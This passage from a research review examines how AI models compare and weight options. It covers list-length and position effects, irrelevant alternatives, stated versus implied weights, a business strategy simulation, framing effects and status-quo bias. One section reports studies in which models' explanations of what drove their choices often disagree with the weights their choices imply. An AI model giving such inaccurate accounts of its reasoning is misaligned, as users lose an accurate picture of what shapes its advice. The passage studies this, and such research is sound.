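Optimists would be right about coverage if the models' lists included a top option as often as the analysts' lists did. Sceptics would have support if the models mainly missed options that few people suggested but specialists rated highly. If analysts and models missed different options, a merged list would be better than either, as advocates of a division of labor expect. Even the merged list would lack options that neither group suggested, though statistical methods can give a rough estimate of how many are missing.

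## Whether AI systems compare and weight options soundly

A longer list helps only if the chooser can still find the best option. Llama-70B's lists of laptops nearly always included one the forum had recommended, but the model picked a different laptop about half the time. Choosing well means comparing all the options fairly and giving each objective the right weight. Researchers have mostly tested these skills separately.

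### Choosing from a long list

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's accuracy changes as the list of options grows. Each question had one correct answer, and the researchers kept adding wrong ones. One task was to find the passage relevant to a question, and another was to match a hospital patient's record to a diagnosis.

| Model | Task | Correct with 5 options | Correct with 160 options |
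|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (2025) | Passages | 88.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Passages | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B (2025) | Passages | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Phi-4-mini (2025) | Diagnoses | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Diagnoses | 98.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-5.4 held up much better on diagnoses than the small open models, but even its accuracy fell to 49% with 640 options.

Any judge who sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on a longer list. Suppose the right diagnosis beats each wrong one with probability *r*, independently of the others. It then comes first among N options with probability

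r^(N−1)

GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% when the options included four wrong diagnoses, which implies that *r* is about 0.996. With that value, the formula predicts 55% accuracy with 160 options and 9% with 640. GPT-5.4 did better than that, so its falling score does not by itself show that it compares options unsoundly.

A preference for options listed early is a clearer fault. Given a list of 160 diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth 81% of the time and Qwen3-30B 46% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Moving the correct answer further down the list, without reordering the wrong ones, made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to choose it. The preference remained when the options were numbered backward, so the models were not just favoring low numbers.

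Lin and colleagues also tested whether the models were just losing track of information in a long text. They kept the list short and added up to about 7,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant text. The average change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 6.4 points to a loss of 6.5, depending on the model and task, which was far smaller than the largest losses from longer lists. Making the wrong options wordier also had a less consistent effect than adding more of them. Losing track of information is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the test with irrelevant text is incomplete, because that text was only about half as long as the text of 155 extra options.

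Two methods each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly 20 points with 160 options. One splits the list into small groups, has the model pick a winner from each, and then compares the winners. The other repeats the question with the options shuffled and combines the answers, which cancels position effects, as pooling judgements of pairs shown in both orders does. Both methods need more computing. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the model's scores but did not stop the decline.

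The length of the list matters little for a clinic with four options, unlike for a company that pools a few hundred ideas from many sessions. On short lists, the effect of order varies with the task. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from 2024 and 2025, on 5,728 two-option dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged. By contrast, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test in which shopping agents built on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini made 77% of their selections from the top half of the products on display.

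### Options that should not matter

Suppose a model gives hiring a nurse a 60% probability of being the clinic's best option and scheduling software 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favor of the nurse. The manager then adds a fish tank for the waiting room as a third option, and the model gives it 10%. If the nurse drops to 54% and the software to 36%, the odds between them are unchanged. If the nurse drops to 40% and the software rises to 50%, adding the fish tank has reversed their order, although it has no bearing on either.

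Decision theorists use the term "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for the rule that a third option should not change how two others compare. The additive value model satisfies it as long as the scales and weights stay fixed, because each option's total depends only on its own scores. The rule has sensible exceptions. A second supplier's offer at half the price is evidence that the first package is overpriced, so it should affect how the software compares with the nurse. Duplicates are another exception when the model returns probabilities. If the manager lists the same software under two names, the nurse's probability should stay at 60% and the two software entries should share the remaining 40%. Keeping the odds between each pair fixed, as the rule requires, would instead cut the nurse's probability to about 43%.

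Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the rule on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They registered their predictions in advance and made 299,463 requests, most of which asked Jev to sort customers' messages by what the customer wanted. For each message, they took the right category and its strongest rival, then added another category and measured how the odds between the original two changed.

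Every kind of added option changed the odds. In the close cases used for this measurement, the odds typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 after the researchers allowed for variation between identical requests. Even adding a news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed the odds. In one set of banking messages, adding an option other than a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice for 5% to 6% of the messages, compared with about 1% when the researchers repeated an identical request. In the close cases, it changed the top choice 14% to 16% of the time.

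Jev handled duplicates more sensibly. When the added option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while strictly applying the rule would have cut it to about 0.49. The paraphrase took most of its share from the wrong answer, as it should. Adding the paraphrase still changed the top choice for 15% of the banking messages.

The distortion grew as the list got longer. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the message, the odds typically changed by a factor of nearly three, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Adding weak options to a list therefore makes the model less accurate, even when it never chooses them.

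Rajput and colleagues also tried to fix this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This made each option's score almost completely independent of the rest of the list, but the highest-scoring option was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's ordinary choice. Judging each option alone loses some of the information that comes from comparing it with the others.

These results come from one specialized model doing a task with right answers, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate of a chatbot advising a clinic. They show that an option can influence a comparison even when it isn't a serious candidate. A small general language model in the same study, Qwen3.5-4B (2026), was less stable than Jev. Adding one option typically changed Qwen's odds by a factor of two to three.

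People break the rule too. In the decoy effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one candidate, but not clearly worse than the other, makes people more likely to choose the first. For example, adding a scheduling package with the same features at a higher price might make the original package look like a bargain and more attractive than the nurse. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites research that found the same effect in language models tuned to follow instructions. Rajput and colleagues added similar options rather than inferior ones, and found that options resembling the wrong answer drew support away from it, the opposite of a decoy effect.

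### Stated weights and implied weights

A model can compare options consistently and still weight the objectives badly. Its stated weights are the ones it reports, and its implied weights are the ones that best explain its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows this distinction from economics, where researchers have long known that what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose. People tend to state ideals or socially desirable answers, but choosing forces them to make trade-offs.

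A single choice reveals little about weights, because many different weights could have produced it. Repeated choices narrow them down. Suppose a researcher rates options A and B as low, medium or high on each objective, and lets dᵢ be the number of levels by which A is better on objective *i*. A standard statistical model then gives the odds of choosing A as

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ βᵢ dᵢ

where βᵢ is the implied weight of objective *i*. If A is one level better on waiting time but two levels worse on cost, and the model chooses A half the time, the two differences cancel out, so waiting time has twice the weight of cost. If A is only one level worse on cost and the model chooses it 73% of the time, the left side is about 1, which puts the weights at 2 and 1. A model that chose this way but wrote that cost mattered most would have stated and implied weights that disagree.

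Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used this method with four small models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano (August 2025). The models chose between pairs of drugs, public policies or software products. Each option was described by four attributes, and neither option in a pair was better on all four. A drug, for example, might have high efficacy, medium safety, low durability and medium adherence (how reliably patients take it). The researchers estimated the weights from 400 problems and tested them on 100 more. They showed each problem in several layouts and repeated it.

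The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems, so the models were not choosing at random. After each choice, the model also said which attribute had mattered most. In 61.0% of cases, its answer matched the attribute that mattered most according to the estimated weights. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

The 61% figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they were. Freedman and Toni identified the main attribute from the choice their formula predicted, even in the fifth of cases where the model chose the other option. When they used the model's actual choice instead, the explanations disagreed with the implied weights in 42% of the cases where two attributes mattered about equally, but in only 11% of the clearest cases.

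The remaining mismatches can still mislead a reader. In 314 of them, the researchers removed either the attribute the model had named or the one its choices pointed to. Removing the named attribute changed the choice 36.0% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the other one. The model's choices are therefore a better guide than its explanation to which fact would change the recommendation.

When Freedman and Toni asked the models for more detail by having them score how decisive each attribute was, the answers were more repeatable but matched the implied weights no better, at 61.3%. A model's account of its weights may therefore be consistent but wrong.

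*Self-Interpretability* compared complete sets of weights instead of only the most important attribute. Its main test used weights that the researchers had instilled by training, but it also covered ordinary decisions, such as which of two cereals the fictional character Jean Valjean would prefer. For the ordinary decisions, the weights the models reported and the weights implied by their choices had a correlation of 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.70. The best result on record for people is about 0.80, so people also show a gap between reported and implied weights.

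The same experiments suggest that a model can learn to apply someone else's weights. After GPT-4o was trained on 50 example choices for each type of decision, its implied weights correlated at 0.84 with those the researchers had set. This result doesn't show how well a model applies weights described in a sentence or two, which is how a clinic manager would normally give them.

An AI system can make a sensible choice without weighing the options sensibly. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between cheaper and premium products. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often when the context suggested buying for pleasure instead of practical use, but their sensitivity to price and quality did not change as people's does. A model that makes the same choices as people but weighs price and quality differently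 may choose differently from them when prices change.

Implied weights can also reveal priorities that nobody asked for. Chen and colleagues labeled each option in the Reddit dilemmas with the value behind it, such as stability or fulfillment, and counted which values won when they conflicted. All three models favored exploration and growth over kindness and connection to others, in dilemmas about careers, friendships and relationships alike. The options that offered growth may have been better in other ways, which could explain some of this preference. But someone deciding whether to leave friends for a new job may get a recommendation that depends on this weighting without knowing it.

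### Building the weights openly

One response is to make the model write out its weights before it chooses. In the analytic hierarchy process, which analysts have used for decades, someone compares criteria two at a time and judges how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. A calculation turns these judgments into weights for a weighted sum, much like the one in the additive value model.

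Suppose a model judges waiting time to be twice as important as cost and four times as important as workload, and cost to be twice as important as workload. These answers are consistent, and they give weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the model had instead judged workload to be twice as important as cost, its answers would contradict one another. The consistency ratio compares the inconsistency in a set of answers with the inconsistency expected from random answers. It is 0 for the first set and about 0.19 for the second, and analysts usually want it below 0.1.

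Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had four models use the whole process to answer legal questions, such as whether a judge's conduct was ethical. GPT-4o-mini (2024) answered 73.3% correctly with ordinary prompting, 78.3% when it followed instructions for the process, and 81.7% when the work was split among several automatically created AI agents. The final benchmark has only 60 questions, so the total gain is about five questions. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models, did worse when they followed the instructions.

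People also had difficulty in the experiment. Pairs of law students trained in the method chose and weighted criteria, and the researchers discarded 12 of the students' 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent. An automatic consistency check is thus useful for both people and models, but it detects only contradictions, so someone who consistently overrates cost will pass.

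Comparing criteria in pairs makes it easy to ignore how much the options differ on each criterion, a mistake that swing weighting is meant to prevent. The question about each pair has to include those differences, as in "Does cutting waits from six weeks to two matter more than saving $50,000?"

*Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts criteria from documents and has a language model play five experts, each of whom ranks the criteria by importance. The system averages the rankings and converts them into weights using the analytic hierarchy process. The researchers ran it on DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, and had language models judge its reports. The judges rated the reports more detailed and better structured than those from simpler methods, but this doesn't show that the weights were right.

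Rankings leave out how much more important one criterion is than another. Suppose all five experts put waiting time first, cost second and workload third. That order fits the clinic's original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, under which the nurse scores highest among the listed options. It also fits weights of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, under which software beats the nurse by 0.55 to 0.54. Converting the ranking to weights picks one set of numbers, and the experts' agreement is no reason to prefer that set. Five roles played by one model are also likely to share its biases. Writing the weights down does let the manager see them and object.

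### Weighing profit against growth

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested comparison and weighting together over a series of decisions in Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and an emerging one brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two. Sales of the established batteries fall around the fourth year, while sales of the emerging ones can grow very quickly, but only after several years of investment. The player loses the job after badly missed forecasts or three years of losses.

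The researchers tested 21 commercial and 13 open models. They replaced the names of the company, technologies and customers so that the models could not simply recall published advice on how to win. They compared the models' results with first attempts by 249 MBA students at a leading American business school between 2018 and 2025.

Allen and McDonald's main score averages total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year, after rescaling each so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. Models from 2022 and 2023 scored much lower than the students. Several models released in late 2024 or early 2025 beat the student average, with OpenAI's o3-mini first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released later in 2025, scored below the student average.

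GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had weaker scores despite relatively high profits, as they earned little revenue from the new technology. In one explanation, GPT-5 called for a pause in all research on the technology, citing long lead times and a poor fit with current demand. Some of the newer models also lost the job early, which reduced their total revenue.

To find out how much the dismissals mattered, Allen and McDonald repeated the test in a basic mode without them. GPT-5 and o3 still earned high profits but little from the new technology. However, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) ranked first overall, and o3-mini dropped noticeably, because much of its earlier lead had come from cautious pricing that helped it avoid dismissal. The decline among newer models is therefore less uniform than the main result suggests.

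The comparison with students is also loose. The students were taking a course that covered disruptive technologies, which probably prepared them to invest in one, and they did the exercise unsupervised. More fundamentally, the simulation's designers built in a new technology that pays off for patient investors. Many promising technologies fail in real markets, and a player who doubted this one would lose points even if such doubts were usually right. One simulation cannot distinguish a general bias toward the core business from a reasonable policy that worked badly in this case.

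The newest models in the published results are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers ran in December 2025. The project's website, *BBB Benchmark*, describes the same decline among the latest models. These models are well behind the best of December 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that newer models are not necessarily better at weighing one objective against another.

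### Whose weights the score uses

The researchers chose to give each outcome a third of the score, and players in the simulation are not told which outcome to maximize. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the composite score is sensitive to its weights and advise reading it alongside the separate outcomes. An invented example shows how much the weights can matter.

| Player | Profit | Total revenue | New-technology revenue | Equal weights | Profit 50%, others 25% each |
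|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The balanced player wins under equal weights, but the cautious one moves ahead once profit gets more than about 47% of the weight. An owner who needs cash within eight years could reasonably prefer the cautious player, but one who plans to sell the company in the ninth year might not.

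Weighting the three outcomes equally also favors growth more than it seems to, because a player that invests successfully in growth tends to gain on two of them. Across the models' runs, total revenue and new-technology revenue had a correlation of 0.76, even though Allen and McDonald had subtracted the overlap between the two.

The rescaling can break the rule about irrelevant alternatives. If an added run earned twice the previous best from the new technology, and the worst run still earned nothing, every other player's score on that outcome would halve. The balanced player's lead would shrink from 0.10 to 0.03, though neither player had changed a decision. Two players with closer scores could swap places. For a related reason, Allen and McDonald warn against comparing composites from different sets of runs.

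They also checked whether the newer models had assumed that profit was the goal. A revised prompt told the models to maximize revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still trailed the best results under the original prompt. Models such as o3-mini, which had done well without the instruction, now invested too heavily in the new technology, ran up losses and lost the job much earlier. Stating a priority changed how much weight the models gave it, but not reliably by the amount the task required.

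### Recommending the long term and acting for the short term

When researchers asked seven models, including GPT-5, to choose between broad strategies, the models favored the long term. But in a simulation, GPT-5 cut spending on the technology that would have paid off later. Across a whole strategy, GPT-5 seems to have given the long term less weight in its decisions than in its stated preference.

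The two results may be compatible. A model gives up nothing by favoring the long term when it only has to state a preference. In the simulation, research spending reduces this year's profit, and a player with poor results may not survive to see the benefit. GPT-5 could value the long term in general and still have wrongly judged the new technology a bad investment, which would be an error of prediction rather than of weighting. Neither study had a model state its priorities for a particular company and then run that company.

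What the client should do depends on which mistake the model has made. If it has made a bad forecast, better evidence about the technology should change its decision. If it gives too little weight to the future, the same evidence may not help, and the client has to correct the weights. A statement in the draft that long-term growth comes first does not show whether the model has made either mistake.

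### Tests that could decide the matter

A good test of how well AI systems compare options would use ones whose results are already known, such as steps clinics have taken to shorten waits. Current models and experienced managers would rank the options after seeing them in different orders, with and without irrelevant options and duplicates. Researchers would count how often the ranking of the original options changed, and separately check how well it matched the actual results. Both checks are necessary because Jev's yes-or-no scores were stable but less accurate.

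To test weighting, researchers should start from the client's weights, because the client needs choices that follow them. Freedman and Toni instead compared models' choices with the models' own explanations. A clinic manager could set weights by swing weighting and give them to a model in ordinary language. The model would then make a few hundred choices between invented options, and researchers could estimate its implied weights from those choices and compare them with the manager's. Repeating this with different managers would show whether the model adapts to each manager's weights or reverts to its own.

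Strategy simulations would be more informative if researchers told every player the objective beforehand, included some cases in which the new technology fails, and had people and late-2026 models play under the same conditions. If the models then beat people on profit, revenue and growth, they would come out ahead however those measures were weighted, and the optimists would have strong evidence. If the models did well only when someone supplied the weights, that would support having people set the priorities and leave much of the comparison to the model. Sceptics would be right to distrust even that arrangement if the models kept returning to the same priorities whatever the client had asked for.

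## Whether recommendations survive rewording

A clinic manager can tell a model that reminder calls have a 60% chance of shortening waits, or that they have a 40% chance of failing to shorten them. The two statements are equivalent, so the model should make the same recommendation in both cases. If it doesn't, the manager's phrasing has affected the recommendation, even if the clinic set its weights carefully.

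### What a fair test requires

A fair test keeps the facts the same and changes only the wording. Researchers then compare how much the model's answers vary across wordings with how much they vary when the same wording is repeated. A request that adds a false premise does not belong in such a test, because it changes the facts.

Researchers can easily forget to compare the effect of rewording with the variation between runs of the same prompt. Suppose a model recommends the nurse in 80% of runs and scheduling software in 20%, whatever the wording. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A researcher who ran each wording once would see about a third of the recommendations change and might wrongly attribute the changes to the wording.

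More generally, let pₖ be the probability of answer *k* under one wording and qₖ its probability under another. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability 1 − Σ pₖqₖ. Subtracting the average disagreement between runs with the same wording leaves

½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

which is zero only if the wording makes no difference.

Plain paraphrases are another useful baseline, because any change of words can alter some answers. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to stress particular values, a short or long time horizon, or vivid detail. These rewrites changed an average of 28.6% of decisions by three small open models from 2024, compared with about 18% for plain paraphrases. Vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Stressing values changed 36% to 47%, though the rewrites pushed against each model's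 original choice and some arguably changed the facts. One, for example, turned "a post with harmful ideology" into a contested idea that raises an open debate.

Two prompts can also imply the same facts but state different ones. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models an imaginary vote in which people who choose B die unless enough others choose it too. B made up 4.3% of answers when the prompt stated that anyone who chooses A survives, and 68.8% when it stated instead that everyone survives if most people choose B, leaving the models to work out that A was safe. The models had to answer with a single letter, so some of the gap may come from their failing to work out what the prompt implied.

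### Chances of success and chances of failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of professional advice. It uses 240 scenarios, 60 each in health care, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights. In one, someone is thinking of investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's start-up. The researchers gave each scenario four different chances of success, from 20% to 80%, and worded each chance three ways, making 2,880 prompts: as the chance of success, as the matching chance of failure, and in a neutral version. Seven models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

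Replacing the chance of success with the matching chance of failure changed the recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. The recommendation switched between yes and no in only 42 comparisons (0.63%).

| Model | Recommendations that changed | Switches between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 32.6% | 0.21% |
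| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 21.6% | 0.11% |

Nearly all the changes, 98.1%, moved into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 cases, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and advised against the action when it read the chance of failure. In another 681, it said yes with the first wording and was uncertain with the second. These two shifts make up 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, it was usually less favorable with the failure wording. Because "uncertain" lies between yes and no, rewording usually moves an answer only one step. That step still matters to a client, who may look for more evidence after "uncertain" but drop the plan after "no".

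The models also rated how risky each action was, from 1 to 5. Failure wording raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. This may be because the failure wording shows the model a larger number in the first case (80%) than in the second (20%).

Random variation between runs accounts for little of the change in answers when a scenario is reworded. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when it differed.

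It is less clear how often the changed advice was a mistake. The prompts did not say how much the start-up would pay if it succeeded, so neither yes nor no was provably right. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a human adviser could reasonably take that as a sign of how much risk the person wants. In a professional analysis, though, the wording often comes from the document that supplied the number. If a clinic copies a failure rate from a supplier's report, the wording doesn't show how much risk the clinic is willing to take.

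### Writing probabilities in a standard form

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. In one, they instructed the model to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the prompt stated the outcome in positive or negative terms, which reduced the share of recommendations that changed from 34.2% to 22.8%. In the other, they rewrote the request before it reached the model, so that every prompt stated both a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome in the same sentence. This reduced the share to 6.7%, about the same as the disagreement between repeated runs.

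The method partly guarantees this success, because the two versions of a request become identical once both contain the same standard sentence. Any remaining disagreement has to be ordinary variation. The 6.7% therefore shows that the conversion removes the difference in wording, but it doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to wording. The advice might still change if the standard sentence put failure first instead of success.

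Standardizing how drafts present figures is easy and useful. A clinic could require every draft to state both the chance that an option works and the chance that it doesn't, so that two managers wouldn't get different advice because they copied the figure from different places. This works only for differences that someone has thought to standardize. It would not help if one request called a nurse "an investment" and another called the same nurse "a recurring cost."

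### Reading more before choosing

More information about the options might also make a model rely less on the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this in November with a version of a famous psychology problem. An outbreak threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The loss version describes the first program's outcome as 400 certain deaths. People tend to choose the first program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

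The researchers presented four scenarios of this kind in both wordings, with the options in random order to cancel out order effects. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards on matters such as cost, timing, side effects and the worst case. In another condition, it saw no cards. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the wording described gains.

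| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap shrank in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. But the researchers had decided in advance to call a gap small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within ten points of zero. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met that standard. In six other combinations, the measured gap was under ten points, but its confidence interval extended beyond ten. The remaining ten showed a clear effect of wording.

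Even the smaller gaps may overstate the effect of reading the cards. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the models that had gambled under the loss wording were the ones with room to switch to the safe option. Some may have switched because of the cards' content while remaining just as sensitive to wording. The models with cards also answered in two stages instead of one, which could have affected their choices.

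For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from the outbreak topic. Without it, their gaps were at most three points with any number of cards. The models may have been repeating a pattern from a problem that appears in many textbooks, or reacting to the explicit mention of deaths. The phrase "200 people are saved" also leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, so the two versions are not perfectly equivalent.

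### When reasoning helps

All six of these models answered without a reasoning step, which the researchers switched off in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that reason before answering did much better in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which tested 20 models on choices between gambles and found two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, were largely insensitive to whether the gambles involved gains or losses, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly sensitive. Comparisons of open models with and without extra training suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for the difference.

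The two models tested in both studies, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were sensitive to wording in each. It is unclear whether reasoning would also have protected a model in the outbreak problem or in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, and the results on the gambles give some reason to doubt it.

One problem offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain $3,500. The gamble is worth $4,000 on average, so a player who wants the highest average payoff should take it. The loss version offers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. The same player should take the certain loss, because the gamble loses $4,000 on average. Winning and losing money are different facts, so the loss version reverses the original choice rather than rewording it. A model passes by doing the arithmetic correctly both times.

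The consistency score that Ge and colleagues used is higher when a model reverses its choice between the two versions. Someone who always took the sure gain and always gambled to avoid the sure loss would also get a perfect score, even though psychologists regard this pattern as the typical human bias. The reasoning models instead got their scores by choosing much as a player who always maximizes the average payoff would. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that player's, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models.

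You can't calculate the right choice in the outbreak problem, where both programs save 200 people on average, or when deciding whether to invest in a friend's start-up with an unknown payoff. On such questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, changed about a third of their recommendations when the wording changed in Zhang and colleagues' main test. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed only 14.1% in the smaller conversational test, so the size of the effect is uncertain even for a single model.

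The most likely interpretation is that reasoning makes a model's recommendations less sensitive to rewording when the request contains enough information to calculate an answer, and helps less when the model has to supply its own judgment. If so, a clinic that provides scores and weights for each option should get more consistent advice than one that only describes its situation, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

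Ge and colleagues also found that models' choices depend on how a probability is presented. When they replaced statements such as "70% chance of $100" with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same odds, the conversational models shifted sharply away from the option with the best average payoff, while the leading reasoning models shifted only moderately. A short record is weaker evidence than a stated probability, so some caution is reasonable. But a manager who pastes in last year's results may get different advice from one who summarizes them as a percentage.

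### Plans that already exist

Another kind of rewording tells the model which option is already in place. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović gave 11 models nearly 55,000 prompts. On policies that involved trade-offs with the climate, the models endorsed a plan 70% of the time if it already existed and 34% of the time if it was new.

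Those two figures come from the most controlled part of the study, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). Six chatbots answered 24 policy questions, with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100. In one question, a political staffer is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines while birds migrate, giving up 1% of the emissions the turbines save. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The six chatbots mostly shared this preference for the status quo, and two newer models from 2026 showed it too.

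The study's other headline number, 7.5, is a ratio of odds, as ScholarPeer points out. The chatbots endorsed existing plans about twice as often as new ones. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, instead describes the models as 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping an existing plan.

Whether a plan already exists is a fact, so a model may have good reason to take it into account. Changing course costs money, disrupts staff and can break promises. An existing plan also has a track record, whereas a new one may have problems that nobody has foreseen. In the additive value model, the clinic should replace its current option only if

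V(new) − V(current) > c

where *c* is the cost of changing, measured on the same scale. The nurse scores 0.62 and scheduling software 0.55. If changing costs 0.10, a clinic that already has the software should keep it, and one that already employs the nurse should keep the nurse. The right recommendation then depends on what is in place. If changing costs only 0.02, both clinics should choose the nurse, and a model that tells the first clinic to keep its software is making a mistake.

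The effort of changing a policy seems too small to explain some of the chatbots' answers. Pausing turbines for a few weeks is easy to introduce or abandon, but the advice still reversed when the pause sacrificed only 1% of the emissions savings. If a chatbot accepted trade-offs up to some limit, the overall percentages would mean that it kept existing plans that sacrificed up to 70% but adopted new ones only up to 34%. That is a very wide gap to attribute to the effort of changing a policy, though the calculation is a simplification and the right width would vary by policy.

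People favor existing arrangements too. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser in which 486 students showed this bias in decisions about budgets, investments and jobs. A manager who already prefers the current arrangement may therefore get a second opinion from a chatbot with the same bias. Wynes suggests asking the chatbot to make the case for something new, but adds that favoring the status quo may be very good in other areas, such as proven medical advice. Even the Waterloo study found no strong sign of the bias for recipes and home heating.

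### Separating the explanations

The turbine example has at least two other possible explanations. The staffer asked about introducing the pause in one version and repealing it in the other, and the chatbot recommended against both. It may be biased toward inaction, or toward answering no. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models giving moral advice favor inaction more strongly than people do, and that the models' answers, unlike people's, also depend on whether the same choice is worded as a "yes" or a "no".

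*CogBias* (2026) notes that psychologists have already separated people's preference for the status quo from their preference for inaction. They do this with cases where keeping things as they are requires action. Suppose a clinic nurse's contract ends on Friday unless the manager renews it. A model that favors the existing arrangement will recommend renewing the contract, while one that favors inaction will recommend letting it lapse. Asking both "Should the clinic renew?" and "Should the clinic let the contract end?" would reveal a preference for answering yes or no.

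Tests should also vary the stated cost of switching. If the request says that switching costs nothing and that the effects of both options are equally certain, a sound adviser has no reason to favor the current option. As the stated cost rises, the adviser should favor the current option more. A model that shows the same preference at every cost does not take the cost into account.

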